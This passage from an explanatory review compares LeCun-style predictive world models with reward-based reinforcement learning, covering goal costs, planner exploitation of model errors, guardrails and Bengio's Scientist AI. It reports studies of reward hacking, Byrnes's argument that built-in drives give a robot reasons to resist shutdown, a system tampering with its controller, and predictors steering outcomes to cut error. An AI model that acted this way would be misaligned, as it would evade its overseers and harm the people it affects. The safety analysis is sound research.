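IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers build in. LeCun argues that the system must not be able to change it, because otherwise the system's behaviour could drift. For a robot, its terms might measure excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests terms for curiosity and for enjoying human company. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which determine how much each term counts.

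To train the critic, the program takes a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time δ afterwards, and reduces the squared difference

(IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ))²

For example, if a robot holds plates by the edge and they often slip a second later, the critic learns to assign a high cost to that grip. The planner can then avoid the grip without predicting as far ahead as the fall. LeCun notes that reinforcement learning methods train their critics to predict future reward in a similar way.

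A critic trained this way can learn only about what the intrinsic cost already measures. If no term in that cost concerns dirty plates, predicting it will never teach the critic that the table should be cleared, so that goal has to come from somewhere else.

LeCun lists four ways to specify what a machine does. Engineers can program the behaviour, write an objective for the machine to minimise, train it to copy an expert's actions, or have it infer the objective an expert seems to be pursuing. The last option suits an ambiguous task fairly well. A machine trained on recordings in which some people use the dishwasher and others use the sink has evidence that both are acceptable. But if nobody in the recordings moves a vase, the machine can't determine whether moving it is forbidden or nobody bothered to. LeCun's 2025 slides still list learning the cost module among the problems to solve.

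The weights matter as much as the terms. Suppose a quick plan has a force cost of 0.8 and a mess cost of 0.1, while a gentle plan has a force cost of 0.1 and a mess cost of 0.3. With equal weights of 1, the totals are 0.9 and 0.4, so the robot chooses the gentle plan. If the configurator raises the weight on mess to 5, the totals become 1.3 and 1.6, so the robot chooses the quick plan and grips harder to get the table cleaner. Someone who asks for a clear table hasn't specified this trade-off, so the configurator has to work it out. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and doesn't specify how it would divide a complex task into subgoals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also lists how to build and train the configurator as an open question.

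### Is a goal cost a reward under another name?

A cost can be treated mathematically as a negative reward. If C(s) is the cost of state s and the reward is −C(s), the plan with the lowest total cost also has the highest total reward. For example, plans with costs of 2 and 9 have rewards of −2 and −9, so the first plan is better by either measure. LeCun himself describes a cost as "a negative reward". Anyone who can't write a reward that distinguishes the sink from the bin can't write such a cost either, so the problem of specifying the task has only moved from training to use.

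In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent can find out what reward an action brings only by trying it. LeCun replies that in his design, the system computes the cost itself, so it can evaluate a state it has only imagined and calculate which small change in its actions would lower the cost. This makes learning more efficient and planning easier, but it doesn't help the owner decide what to ask the system to do.

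Still, specifying the task later has advantages. A reward used in training has to give sensible scores to everything the agent might do in every kitchen where it practises, whereas a goal supplied at the time of use only has to work for one table on one evening. The person who supplies the goal can see that table and knows that the dishwasher is broken. If the goal is wrong, the owner can change it without retraining the model.

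The disadvantage is that nobody has tested the owner's new goal. Engineers can watch how a policy behaves under its training reward for weeks before they sell the robot, and they can correct the reward if the robot throws plates away. When an owner supplies a new goal, the planner searches hundreds of plans and picks the one that scores best on that goal, even if it isn't what the owner wanted.

Systems that use rewards can also receive their goal late. Plan2Explore received its reward function only after it had finished exploring, and Dosovitskiy and Koltun's Doom agent could switch to new goal weights at run time. This flexibility comes from learning that isn't tied to one task. Prediction is a good way to learn like this, but researchers can still express the later goal as a reward.

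Manyika raised a related objection in his interview with LeCun. He said that a search needs an objective, but scientists often explore without knowing what they are looking for. LeCun replied that a system could be curious, trying actions whose results it is unsure about. Like other forms of curiosity, this would help the system find where it could learn something, but not judge which discoveries are worth having. LeCun seems to accept this limit, since he expects people to keep telling AI systems what to work on.

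### Can the model learn which details to ignore?

If the latent state left out everything the owner doesn't care about, a goal photograph would specify no more than the owner's request. Two photographs of a clear table, one with the dishes in the dishwasher and one with them by the sink, would have the same latent state. This would be the best defense of the argument, because the model would resolve the ambiguity by itself.

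Zhang and colleagues' work on H-JEPA provides some evidence that a detailed latent state is a poor basis for measuring distance to a goal when the goal is more abstract than the state, such as when a robot has to reach a place in any pose. They mapped the distance from every position in AntMaze to a chosen point. In the most detailed latent space, nearly all distant positions looked equally far away, so a planner got little guidance until it was almost at the goal. In the more abstract spaces, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors.

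They also tested the abstract spaces without subgoals, changing only the goal cost. A two-level H-JEPA did best in AntMaze, with a success rate of 31.3%, compared with 18.0% for LeWorldModel. The size of the gain is uncertain because each model had only three training runs, but in every multilevel model they tested in AntMaze, at least one abstract cost beat the detailed one. Abstract costs also helped in FourRoom.

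H-JEPA's higher levels gave no clear benefit in Push-T or the cube task, and that result matters more for the table. In AntMaze, the details that the higher levels drop because they are hard to predict, such as leg pose, also don't matter to anyone. But a plate by the sink stays where it is, so its position is easy to predict and training doesn't push the higher levels to drop it. Training on prediction alone can't separate acceptable arrangements of the table from unacceptable ones, because all of them are equally predictable.

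### The case for reward

Silver and Sutton agree that rewards are hard to write for everyday tasks. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they acknowledge that agents that mastered games with precise rewards did not extend that success to open-ended problems with "seemingly ill-defined rewards". They conclude that agents need better rewards.

Their position builds on two separate hypotheses. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as a reward. The reward-is-enough hypothesis, from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), is that an agent that maximises even a simple reward in a rich environment will acquire the abilities we call intelligence. The paper's example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. To do its job well, the robot would need perception to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, memory to find them, language to predict mess from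 conversation, and social skills to persuade children to make less mess.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much for intelligence, because many different rewards would demand the same abilities. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness and one rewarded for healthy meals would both have to learn to see and handle objects. This is a good argument that a vague reward can still teach useful skills, but it doesn't help with ambiguity, because a robot's behaviour still depends on which reward it has. The two robots may be equally skilled and do quite different things with the leftovers.

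They argue that an ambiguous task can still have a usable reward, because people can give a reward without being able to write a formula for it. In the kitchen example, a person could occasionally inspect the kitchen and rate how clean it is. People can also press a thumbs-up button, fill in a survey or comment in ordinary language, which works for goals they can describe only as "I'll know it when I see it."

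Having a person judge every attempt takes a lot of time. If a robot needs 10,000 attempts to learn to clear a table, and each takes five minutes, someone would have to watch for more than 800 hours to judge them all. A reward model trained on a sample of these judgements would reduce the work, but its scores for the other attempts would be estimates.

Silver and Sutton propose a more flexible reward, which a neural network computes from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user is unhappy with the results, this feedback adjusts the network. The agent learns from plentiful measurements, and a small amount of human feedback determines which of them count toward the reward.

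This network does much the same job as LeCun's configurator, since both turn a vague request into a number. Silver and Sutton at least say that the user's satisfaction would train it, though they only sketch the idea and report no experiment. They also want agents to plan with a world model that predicts reward along with everything else. So both sides agree that a machine should predict the results of its actions and that a person should be able to redirect it. They disagree mainly about whether prediction or reward should do most of the training. In response to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, LeCun argues that if a model learns by predicting the world, most of its parameters are trained on observations, and reward plays a minor role. Glukhov (2022) goes further in *Reward is not enough*, arguing that maximising reward fails to explain many intelligent activities, including perception,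 language and imitation.

Silver and Sutton object to asking people to judge results in advance. In their example, the reward for a cake recipe could depend on what an expert thinks of the proposal or on whether someone who ate the cake found it tasty. An agent trained on the expert's opinion can't discover recipes that the expert underrates. Showing the owner four predicted tables has the same weakness. The owner might reject the sink because it looks untidy and never learn that it makes washing up easier. But asking first is much safer when a mistake would break something.

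### What a reward can't express

The reward hypothesis is false if the reward can depend only on the current state and action and the state leaves out something relevant. Suppose a robot regularly passes people in the kitchen and in the hall, and its owner doesn't mind which side it passes on as long as it always uses the same one. The state doesn't record which side the robot used before.

No reward of this kind can make both "always left" and "always right" optimal without also making mixed policies optimal. If both earn the highest possible return, then left and right are each a best action in both rooms. Passing on the left in the kitchen and on the right in the hall is then optimal too, which the owner wanted to rule out.

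The designer can fix this by adding the robot's last choice to the state and penalising the robot for switching sides. The result therefore weakens the reward hypothesis less than it first appears to, but it shows that the designer needs to know in advance what the state has to record. LeCun's total cost has the same limit, because it also adds up separate scores for each predicted state. A model that scores a whole predicted sequence at once avoids this limit.

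Rewards also can't express absolute priorities. Suppose the owner wants the robot never to risk breaking a glass just to save time. If breaking a glass loses 1,000 points and saving a minute earns 1, the robot will accept any risk below 1 in 1,000 to save a minute. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. A goal cost has the same problem because it is also a single finite number averaged over outcomes. A planner could instead reject every plan whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed limit, though someone would have to choose the limit.

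"Clear the table" is hard mainly because the owner can't list the 128 acceptable arrangements, and may not know what they think about the vase until they see it on the sideboard. The two earlier examples have little to do with this difficulty. A reward of 1 for each acceptable arrangement and 0 for everything else would express the owner's wishes perfectly. But proofs about which goals a reward can express don't show whether anyone can find the right reward.

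### Which parts of the argument survive?

Many everyday tasks have no reward that an engineer could write down in advance, and Silver and Sutton largely accept this. These tasks can still have a reward, because people can often judge a result that they couldn't have described.

The best-supported claim is that a model can learn from observations without a reward, as LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2 both did. People still had to choose suitable recordings for training, but nobody had to decide what counts as a cleared table before the model could learn how plates move.

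Only the claim that prediction allows looser goals is wrong as stated. Giving the goal later is an advantage, because the owner knows more by then and can correct mistakes easily. But how loose a goal is depends on its form, and the goal photographs that current reward-free planners mostly use are the least suitable form for a task with many good results. Text and learned preferences are looser, but they rely on another model that has learned what people want, and a reward-trained system can use the same model.

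One predictive model could serve many tasks that nobody had scored when it was trained, as long as someone can score the results, or at least recognise a good one, when the system acts. Prediction makes this easier by letting a person compare possible results before any of them happens, which reward alone does not do. None of the planning experiments with LeWorldModel, V-JEPA 2 or H-JEPA tested this benefit, because each gave the planner a fixed goal and measured how close it came.

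## Does removing the reward also remove reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the designers meant. For example, a robot rewarded only for clearing dishes off the table might throw them in the bin. Systems trained without reward seem to avoid the problem, because nothing in their training gives a higher score for cheating.

The claim that removing the reward removes reward hacking is much more convincing for a system that only answers questions than for one that acts. A pure predictor only estimates what will happen. A planner searches for the actions with the lowest goal cost, so it still has a measure of success, which it calculates from its own predictions. A bad plan can therefore score well if either the goal cost or the prediction is wrong.

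### How a planner exploits its model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines reward hacking and model exploitation in the same way. Two rewards are hackable if one gives policy π a higher expected return than policy π′ while the other ranks them the opposite way. Model exploitation keeps the reward fixed and compares the real environment T with a learned model T′. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

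J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

where J is the expected return. In other words, π works better in reality, but π′ looks better in the model.

The paper proves that if an agent can choose any policy, including ones that change over time, the only models that can't be exploited are those that rank all policies correctly and those that rate them all equally. If the list of policies is finite, a designer can generally find an imperfect reward that never reverses the true ranking, but the same conditions don't guarantee that an imperfect model with this property exists. These proofs show only that the model ranks some pair of policies wrongly, and a planner might never choose either of them.

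*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early example from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system. The policy had to survive fireballs inside the system's reward-free model of the game Doom, and it learned to extinguish them, which is impossible in the real game.

Searching through more plans makes this more likely. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring*, write the predicted cost of a plan a as

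c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

where ε is the prediction error. If the plans are about equally good in reality and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winning plan looks better than it is by roughly σ√(2 log N), where N is the number of plans. That is 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

### Measuring exploitation in learned world models

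A plan can fail because the planner exploited its model or because the search missed a good plan. Jia and colleagues separated these causes by using tasks with a known solution. If the known solution scored better under the planner's own objective than everything the planner had tried, they attributed the failure to the search. Otherwise, they attributed it to the scoring.

In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the researchers blamed the scoring for all 67 failures of a DINO-WM model. In one task, the model predicted that a plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open. When the researchers applied the goal cost to the frames the robot actually reached, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the predicted frames, it scored 0.54.

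A search four times larger lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43. With a second model, the number solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance. V-JEPA 2-AC failed only 10 of 90 short tasks in a simulated kitchen, and the scoring caused those failures too, though a robot that stood still would have solved 69 of the 90.

In Push-T, by contrast, the search caused 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures. Jia and colleagues then changed only the precision of the predictor's stored weights. In a separate set of 32 tasks, cutting the precision to 4 bits raised the share of failures due to scoring from 22% to 91%. This is good evidence that prediction errors cause the exploitation, because the task and the planner stayed the same.

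Planning by gradient descent has the same weakness. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran H-JEPA's planner for up to 90 improvement steps in AntMaze and carried out its plans from identical starting states. The real error at the end of the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the gap between predicted and real error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

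The model also had to choose among eight plans. It picked the best one 12% of the time when the plans came from long gradient searches, about the same as chance, and 27% of the time when they came from recorded behaviour. The model could still compare ordinary plans, but it was bad at comparing the ones the search produced.

Models trained on squared error predict the average of the possible outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) points out that this can hide a danger even in an ordinary plan. Suppose a shortcut gets a robot to its goal 90% of the time and sends it down a staircase 10% of the time. The average outcome is close to the goal, so the planner takes the shortcut without predicting a fall.

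### When the goal cost is wrong

A better model would have prevented the mistake with the door, and the next camera frame at least reveals it. Neither the model nor the frame helps if the goal cost itself is wrong, because the real outcome then also scores well, even when it isn't what the designer wanted.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reports such a fault in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on Two-Room, where a dot has to move through a door. The average latent distance between two positions rose from 15.9 when they were within 20 units of each other to 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. A planner far from the goal can therefore reduce its latent distance to the goal by moving further away. When the goal was 100 steps away, the planner failed in 37 of 50 trials, and in 26 of those the dot ended further from the goal than it started.

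Singh then replaced the goal cost with an estimate of the number of steps between two frames, learned from the recordings. This raised success from 26% to 98% without changing the world model. With the original LeWorldModel weights, whose predictions were less accurate, the same kind of cost raised success only from 14% to 34%, while a simpler cost based on the dot's position reached 70%. These results come from one simple environment.

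*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) gives broader evidence. It replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, so every prediction was exact. A goal cost measured along the paths between latent states still beat plain latent distance by 16 to 81 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

### Penalties for uncertainty

The usual remedy for model exploitation is to avoid plans whose results are uncertain. Engineers train several models and add their disagreement D to the cost:

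C_safe = C + λD

where λ sets how cautious the planner is. In the earlier example, the planner wrongly chose plan C, with a predicted cost of 1, over plan A, with a cost of 2. If the disagreement is 0.8 for C and 0.1 for A, then with λ = 2 the costs become 2.6 and 2.2, so the planner chooses A. Plan2Explore uses the same quantity with the opposite sign, to seek out uncertainty.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that, in a reward-trained robot, a more cautious setting (a larger λ) narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward but also lowered the imagined reward.

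A bigger problem is that models can agree and all be wrong. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three DINO-WM predictors on Push-T and then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, but the predictors' disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The predictors did not use the block's response to being pushed, so their predictions contained no information about the new floor. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied set of predictors would help.

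Disagreement is also unreliable in Dreamer's type of model. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that long imagined sequences tend to drift back towards familiar states, where disagreement is low even when the real robot would be somewhere else. If those familiar states also have high rewards, the model overestimates the return.

Another remedy is to keep the plan close to recorded behaviour. Liu and colleagues generate plans with a network trained on recordings, improve them for only a few steps, and penalise changes from the original proposal. Picking the best of 100 proposals without improving them gave a real error of 20.2, lower than gradient search reached at any point they tested. In Metaworld, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 most relevant demonstrations and ignored the model. This solved 127 of 168 tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose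 among the same demonstrations. Both methods need recordings of similar tasks, and Jia and colleagues' method also needed the robot hand's goal position.

Engineers can also correct the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains it further on the results of its own plans, or on recordings altered to make its predictions as bad as possible. This removes flaws that the planner has found or is likely to find, but others may remain.

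### Can guardrails make a planner safe?

LeCun argues that systems that plan are easier to control than systems that only imitate or follow a trained policy. Designers can add guardrails, which are fixed terms in the system's objective that penalise dangerous actions. The system chooses actions by minimising the whole objective, so it can't ignore these terms. He concludes that people can steer the system by choosing its objective.

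This is an advantage when the danger is easy to measure, such as too much force in a robot's arm. But the planner applies the guardrail to predicted states, so a term that penalises collisions can't prevent a collision that the model fails to predict.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises the more basic objection that nobody knows what to put in LeCun's intrinsic cost, the part that engineers build in and the system can't change. LeCun suggests terms such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that these give a capable system reasons to resist control, because a robot can't recharge or explore while it is switched off. Most other goals create similar reasons, so deleting those three terms wouldn't solve the problem.

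LeCun also wants terms that make the system care about people, but describes them only briefly. In one approach Byrnes considers, people would label videos of the robot's surroundings by how happy the humans in them seem, and engineers would train a scoring network on the labels and then freeze it. The robot could then get an excellent score by keeping people on heroin, as long as they kept thanking it.

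Byrnes expects such a network to fail because the system would meet situations unlike those in the labelled videos. The critic, which predicts future cost, would also have to judge plans unlike anything that had happened. The planner makes both problems worse by searching for whatever scores best, including situations that the scoring network misjudges. The Metaworld results show this mechanism on a small scale, although a half-open door is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave.

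Byrnes's reconstruction may not match what LeCun has in mind. One commenter objected that the cost module would receive latent states, not video. Byrnes replied that this could make labelling harder, since people would have to judge states they can't easily interpret.

A published reply argues that engineers might be able to make a modified design's goals match human ones. The modified design adds a controller that records how much each plan depends on caring about people and how much on goals such as power or resources. If the balance were unusual, the system would stop and plan again. Further critics would check whether plans follow sound ethics and science.

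The reply admits that the controller could fail and that the system might tamper with it. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code would implement the extra critics, even if they only had to reflect one person's views. The controller is useful as an additional check, but it would also rely on learned judgements, so a planner might find plans that fool it too.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

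A pure predictor doesn't search for actions, so it can't exploit its model in this way. It can still affect the world if people act on its answers.

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes distinguishes prediction from "postdiction", guessing something that has already happened. A language model trained on old text learns by postdiction, because someone wrote the next word before the model guessed it. Training therefore doesn't favor influencing the answer. If the model instead trains on events that happen after its guess, it can sometimes reduce its error by changing them.

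Byrnes's example is a model that learns to predict share prices while people secretly watch its predictions. When it predicts a rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its predictions of a rise come true more often, so it gradually stops predicting falls. He suggests three ways to avoid this: stop training before anyone reads the predictions, keep decisions based on them from affecting its later data, or tell the model what people did.

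Publishing a prediction can change the outcome, so sometimes several different predictions would each be accurate if published. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published estimate is below 50%, but a 99% chance if it is higher, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Both 10% and 99% are then accurate once published. The average loss, −log p, where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, is 0.33 for the first and 0.06 for the second. A predictor trained on the results of its published estimates would therefore do better by publishing 99%, which makes the bank likely to fail. This is close to reward hacking, except that the predictor lowers its prediction error instead of raising its reward.

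In other cases, no prediction comes true. If drivers avoid a road whenever a website predicts more than a 50% chance of a traffic jam there, a high estimate prevents a jam and a low estimate helps cause one.

Byrnes is mildly optimistic that careful training can prevent a predictor from manipulating the world, but he adds that this would do almost nothing to make a larger system safe if that system also plans. A commenter raised a different risk, that training might produce a network with its own goals because such a network is a simple way to predict well. Byrnes thinks a network that can't plan in the real world would be simpler and predict equally well, but he isn't certain.

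### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal and the nonprofit LawZero, wants to build a powerful predictor without goals, called "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced the idea, argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and only limited ways to act.

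The newest version comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It has three stages:

1. A program rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. For example, it records that a company said its product was safe, but doesn't record as a fact that the product is safe.
2. The predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all this evidence. It can also generate possible explanations and use their probabilities to improve its answer.
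3. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate whether giving an answer or taking an action would cause harm. If the risk is too high, the system withholds the answer.

The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, log[p/(1 − p)], with and without the answer. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by 2.3, so a system with a limit of 1 would withhold the answer.

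The central rule is that training must be consequence-invariant, meaning it must never favour a predictor because of what happened after someone used its answers. Engineers train each version on a fixed dataset and don't choose between versions by how well their published predictions turned out. In the bank example, the predictor would estimate the results of publishing 10% and of publishing 99%, but training wouldn't favour either announcement.

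Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and the multiplier to be small because training doesn't reward harm. But they don't measure either number in a trained system. The commenter's objection to Byrnes also applies here. If networks with hidden goals are a simple way to predict well, training could favour them without rewarding harm.

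Bengio and colleagues propose that when several predictions would each come true if made, the surrounding software should choose one by explicit rules that people can inspect. This keeps the choice out of training, but someone still has to decide which outcome is preferable. The predictor might also contain information that it can't express in words, a problem they say they have only partly solved. They haven't yet specified the program that rewrites the data, and their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

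The last exclusion matters because they propose using the predictor as a guardrail for such agents. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. An agent that proposes one harmful action has a 0.1% chance of getting it approved, but one that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other, partly independent checks, which would help as long as they don't make the same mistakes.

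## How do predictive and reward-trained systems compare in practice?

A fair comparison needs systems that learn from the same experience. Several research groups have run such tests on recordings that contain no rewards, and no approach did best in all of them. Reinforcement learning did better on a simple navigation task with plenty of good recordings, while planning with a predictive model did better when recordings were scarce or the surroundings changed. Most of these tests used small simulated tasks, though, and the most capable systems learn from both prediction and reward.

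### Reinforcement learning from recordings without rewards

Reinforcement learning can use recordings that lack rewards because a program can add rewards afterwards. The program picks a later frame from a recording, treats it as the goal, and gives a reward for reaching it. Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning (GCIQL) uses these rewards to learn how valuable each action is for each goal. Goal-conditioned implicit value learning (GCIVL) is simpler and learns only the value of each state.

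These methods can't try new actions, so they have to avoid guessing about actions that nobody recorded. They do this with a lopsided loss:

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

Here u is the target value minus the current estimate, and 1(u < 0) is 1 if the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the recordings that pass through a state lead to a value of 1 and half lead to 0. Minimizing the ordinary squared error gives an estimate of 0.5. With τ = 0.9, the estimate is 0.9, because the loss weights the squared error nine times as heavily when the estimate is too low as when it is too high. The estimate is therefore biased towards the best outcomes in the recordings.

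The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. The weight is e^(βA), where A is how much better the action turned out and β sets how selective the policy is. With β = 3, an action with A = 0.5 gets a weight of 4.5, and one with A = −0.5 gets 0.22.

Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) copies every recorded action with equal weight. It uses neither a reward nor a world model, so it is a useful baseline for both approaches.

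### LeWorldModel task by task

Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with all three methods and with two other reward-free world models, PLDM and DINO-WM. Huang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026), in *LeFlow*, list the scores of the other methods, and Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, list LeWorldModel's. These are the success rates in percent:

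| Method | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 |
| PLDM | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 |
| DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| GCBC (copying) | 100 | – | 75 | 84 |
| GCIVL (reward) | 100 | – | 33 | 56 |
| GCIQL (reward) | 100 | – | 20 | 64 |
| Random actions | 0 | 10 | 2 | 48 |

LeWorldModel's clearest win was on Push-T, where it solved 96% of trials and the two reinforcement learning methods solved 33% and 20%. But a policy that ignored reward and only copied the expert recordings solved 75%. This suggests that the two reinforcement learning methods made poor use of those recordings, so their low scores are weak evidence against reward in general. On Two-Room, the easiest task, both reinforcement learning methods solved every trial and LeWorldModel beat only random actions.

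Doing nothing often counts as success on Cube, as Fu and colleagues found. In the trials of *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), it succeeded 56% of the time. The paper therefore rescales each score s as

(s − f) / (100 − f) × 100

where f is the score for doing nothing. This turns LeWorldModel's 74 into 40.9, and PLDM's score in the same trials falls from 62.7 to 15.2. If the 48% for random actions in the table serves as f, DINO-WM gets 73, copying 69, LeWorldModel 50 and GCIQL 31. The order stays the same, but the gaps are wider.

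The comparison is also uneven because the copying and reinforcement learning policies used image features from DINOv2, the large pretrained image model, while LeWorldModel learned its own encoder from scratch. DINO-WM also uses DINOv2 features, so it gives the cleanest comparison with the policies. It tied with GCIQL on Two-Room and beat it by 54 points on Push-T and 22 on Cube. Against copying, it scored 100 to 100 on Two-Room, 74 to 75 on Push-T and 86 to 84 on Cube. With the same features and recordings, planning was much better than these reinforcement learning methods but no better than copying.

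Maes and colleagues also report 92% for DINO-WM on Push-T, probably for a version that receives the agent's position as well as images. That version would beat copying, but it uses extra information.

The test favours copying because each trial's start and goal come from the same recording, 25 steps apart. The system has 50 steps to reach the goal, and the recording already shows a way to do it in 25, often a skilful one.

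LeWorldModel's results held up fairly well when other researchers repeated them. Oberweger and colleagues ran the released model on 500 trials per task and got 86% on Two-Room, 82% on Reacher, 86% on Push-T and 70% on Cube. The largest drop from the original results was 10 points, on Push-T.

Much of LeWorldModel's weakness on Two-Room and Cube seems to come from its search for actions. Huang and colleagues kept its encoder and predictor unchanged and replaced the search with LeFlow, which works as follows:

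1. A network trained on the recordings generates several possible paths of latent states from the current frame to the goal.
2. Another network works out which actions would produce each step of each path.
3. LeWorldModel predicts where those actions would really lead, and the system picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal.

LeFlow solved 100% of trials on Two-Room, 100% on Cube, 95% on Push-T and 87% on Reacher, compared with 82%, 73%, 89% and 68% for LeWorldModel's usual search. LeFlow matched or beat every other method in the table on three tasks and came within one percentage point of the best on Push-T. Like LeWAM's action proposer, it needs no reward and learns from the recordings which routes people or programs usually take.

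### When the recordings get worse

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, studied how the quality of the recordings affects each approach. They made 23 datasets for two navigation environments and tested six methods, including PLDM, which they designed. In one comparison, all the methods learned from 3 million steps in a two-room environment. In the "good" dataset, about 35% of recordings passed through the door between the rooms. In another, none did, but the agent still had to go through the door in the test:

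| Method | Good recordings | No recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM (planning) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

PLDM ranked last when trained on good recordings. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model that learns only how things move gains little extra from recordings of skilled behaviour, whereas a policy can imitate that behaviour.

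When the training data contained no trips through the door, most of the policies failed because every goal they had practised was in the room where they started. PLDM did somewhat better because it had learned how movements change the agent's position. HILP did best. It is a reinforcement learning method that learns a latent space in which distance matches the number of steps between two states, then trains a policy to move in any direction in that space. The policy can therefore cross into the other room without having practised that trip. However, HILP needed more data than the other methods. With only a few thousand steps of data, PLDM did best and still reached the goal in nearly half of the trials.

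Planning also did better when the task changed from reaching a goal to escaping a pursuer. To adapt PLDM, the researchers only had to reverse the sign of the goal cost, so that the planner maximised the agent's distance from the pursuer. PLDM escaped more often than HILP, and the other methods can't do this task because their policies can only approach a goal.

PLDM's biggest advantage was in new mazes. All six methods succeeded in at least 97% of trials on a single fixed maze, but when they trained on as few as five layouts and faced unfamiliar ones, only PLDM reliably reached the goal. A policy has to learn which way to turn in each maze, while a model can learn that walls block movement and leave the route to the planner. PLDM's design for this test may also have helped. It stored the maze as a grid and predicted with a small network that applies the same rule everywhere in the grid, which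 suits rearranged walls.

The price was speed. A 200-step trial took 13.4 seconds with PLDM and 0.12 seconds with GCIQL, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

### Longer tasks

A goal 25 steps away is an easy test for a planner. *SAGE* (2026) tested DINO-WM on more distant goals. On Push-T, DINO-WM succeeded in 2.0% of trials with goals 100 steps away. On Cube, it succeeded in 63.3% of trials at 100 steps and 22.7% at 150.

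Planners that also learn values can do much better. *VPFlow* (2026) combines an imperfect world model with predicted values and tests the combination on OGBench, a collection of simulated goal-reaching tasks. On 17 datasets in which the system receives exact positions instead of images, it averaged 63.2%, nearly twice GCIQL's 32.9%. With camera images, results were mixed. VPFlow scored 34.8% on tasks with cubes, compared with 21.0% for the best model-free method, but only 18.3% on puzzles, compared with 28.2% for GCIVL. Three other model-based systems scored zero on 12 of the 13 image datasets.

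A planner can also use a predicted reward without learning values. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes a planner that predicts only whether a plan will earn the environment's reward for reaching the goal. It was competitive with six model-free methods on OGBench. Another planner beat it in most environments by grouping states into clusters and searching for a route between them, which suggests that performance on long tasks depends heavily on the search.

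A planner trained with rewards can still fail when its world model is wrong. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested TD-MPC2, which trains its world model to predict rewards and values. TD-MPC2 normally collects new experience while it learns, but here it had only fixed recordings. It solved 12% of Push-T trials and 4% of Cube trials, compared with LeWorldModel's 94% and 72%. The researchers suspect that TD-MPC2's planner chose actions unlike any in the recordings, for which the model's predictions were wrong. Collecting new experience could have allowed it to find and correct these errors.

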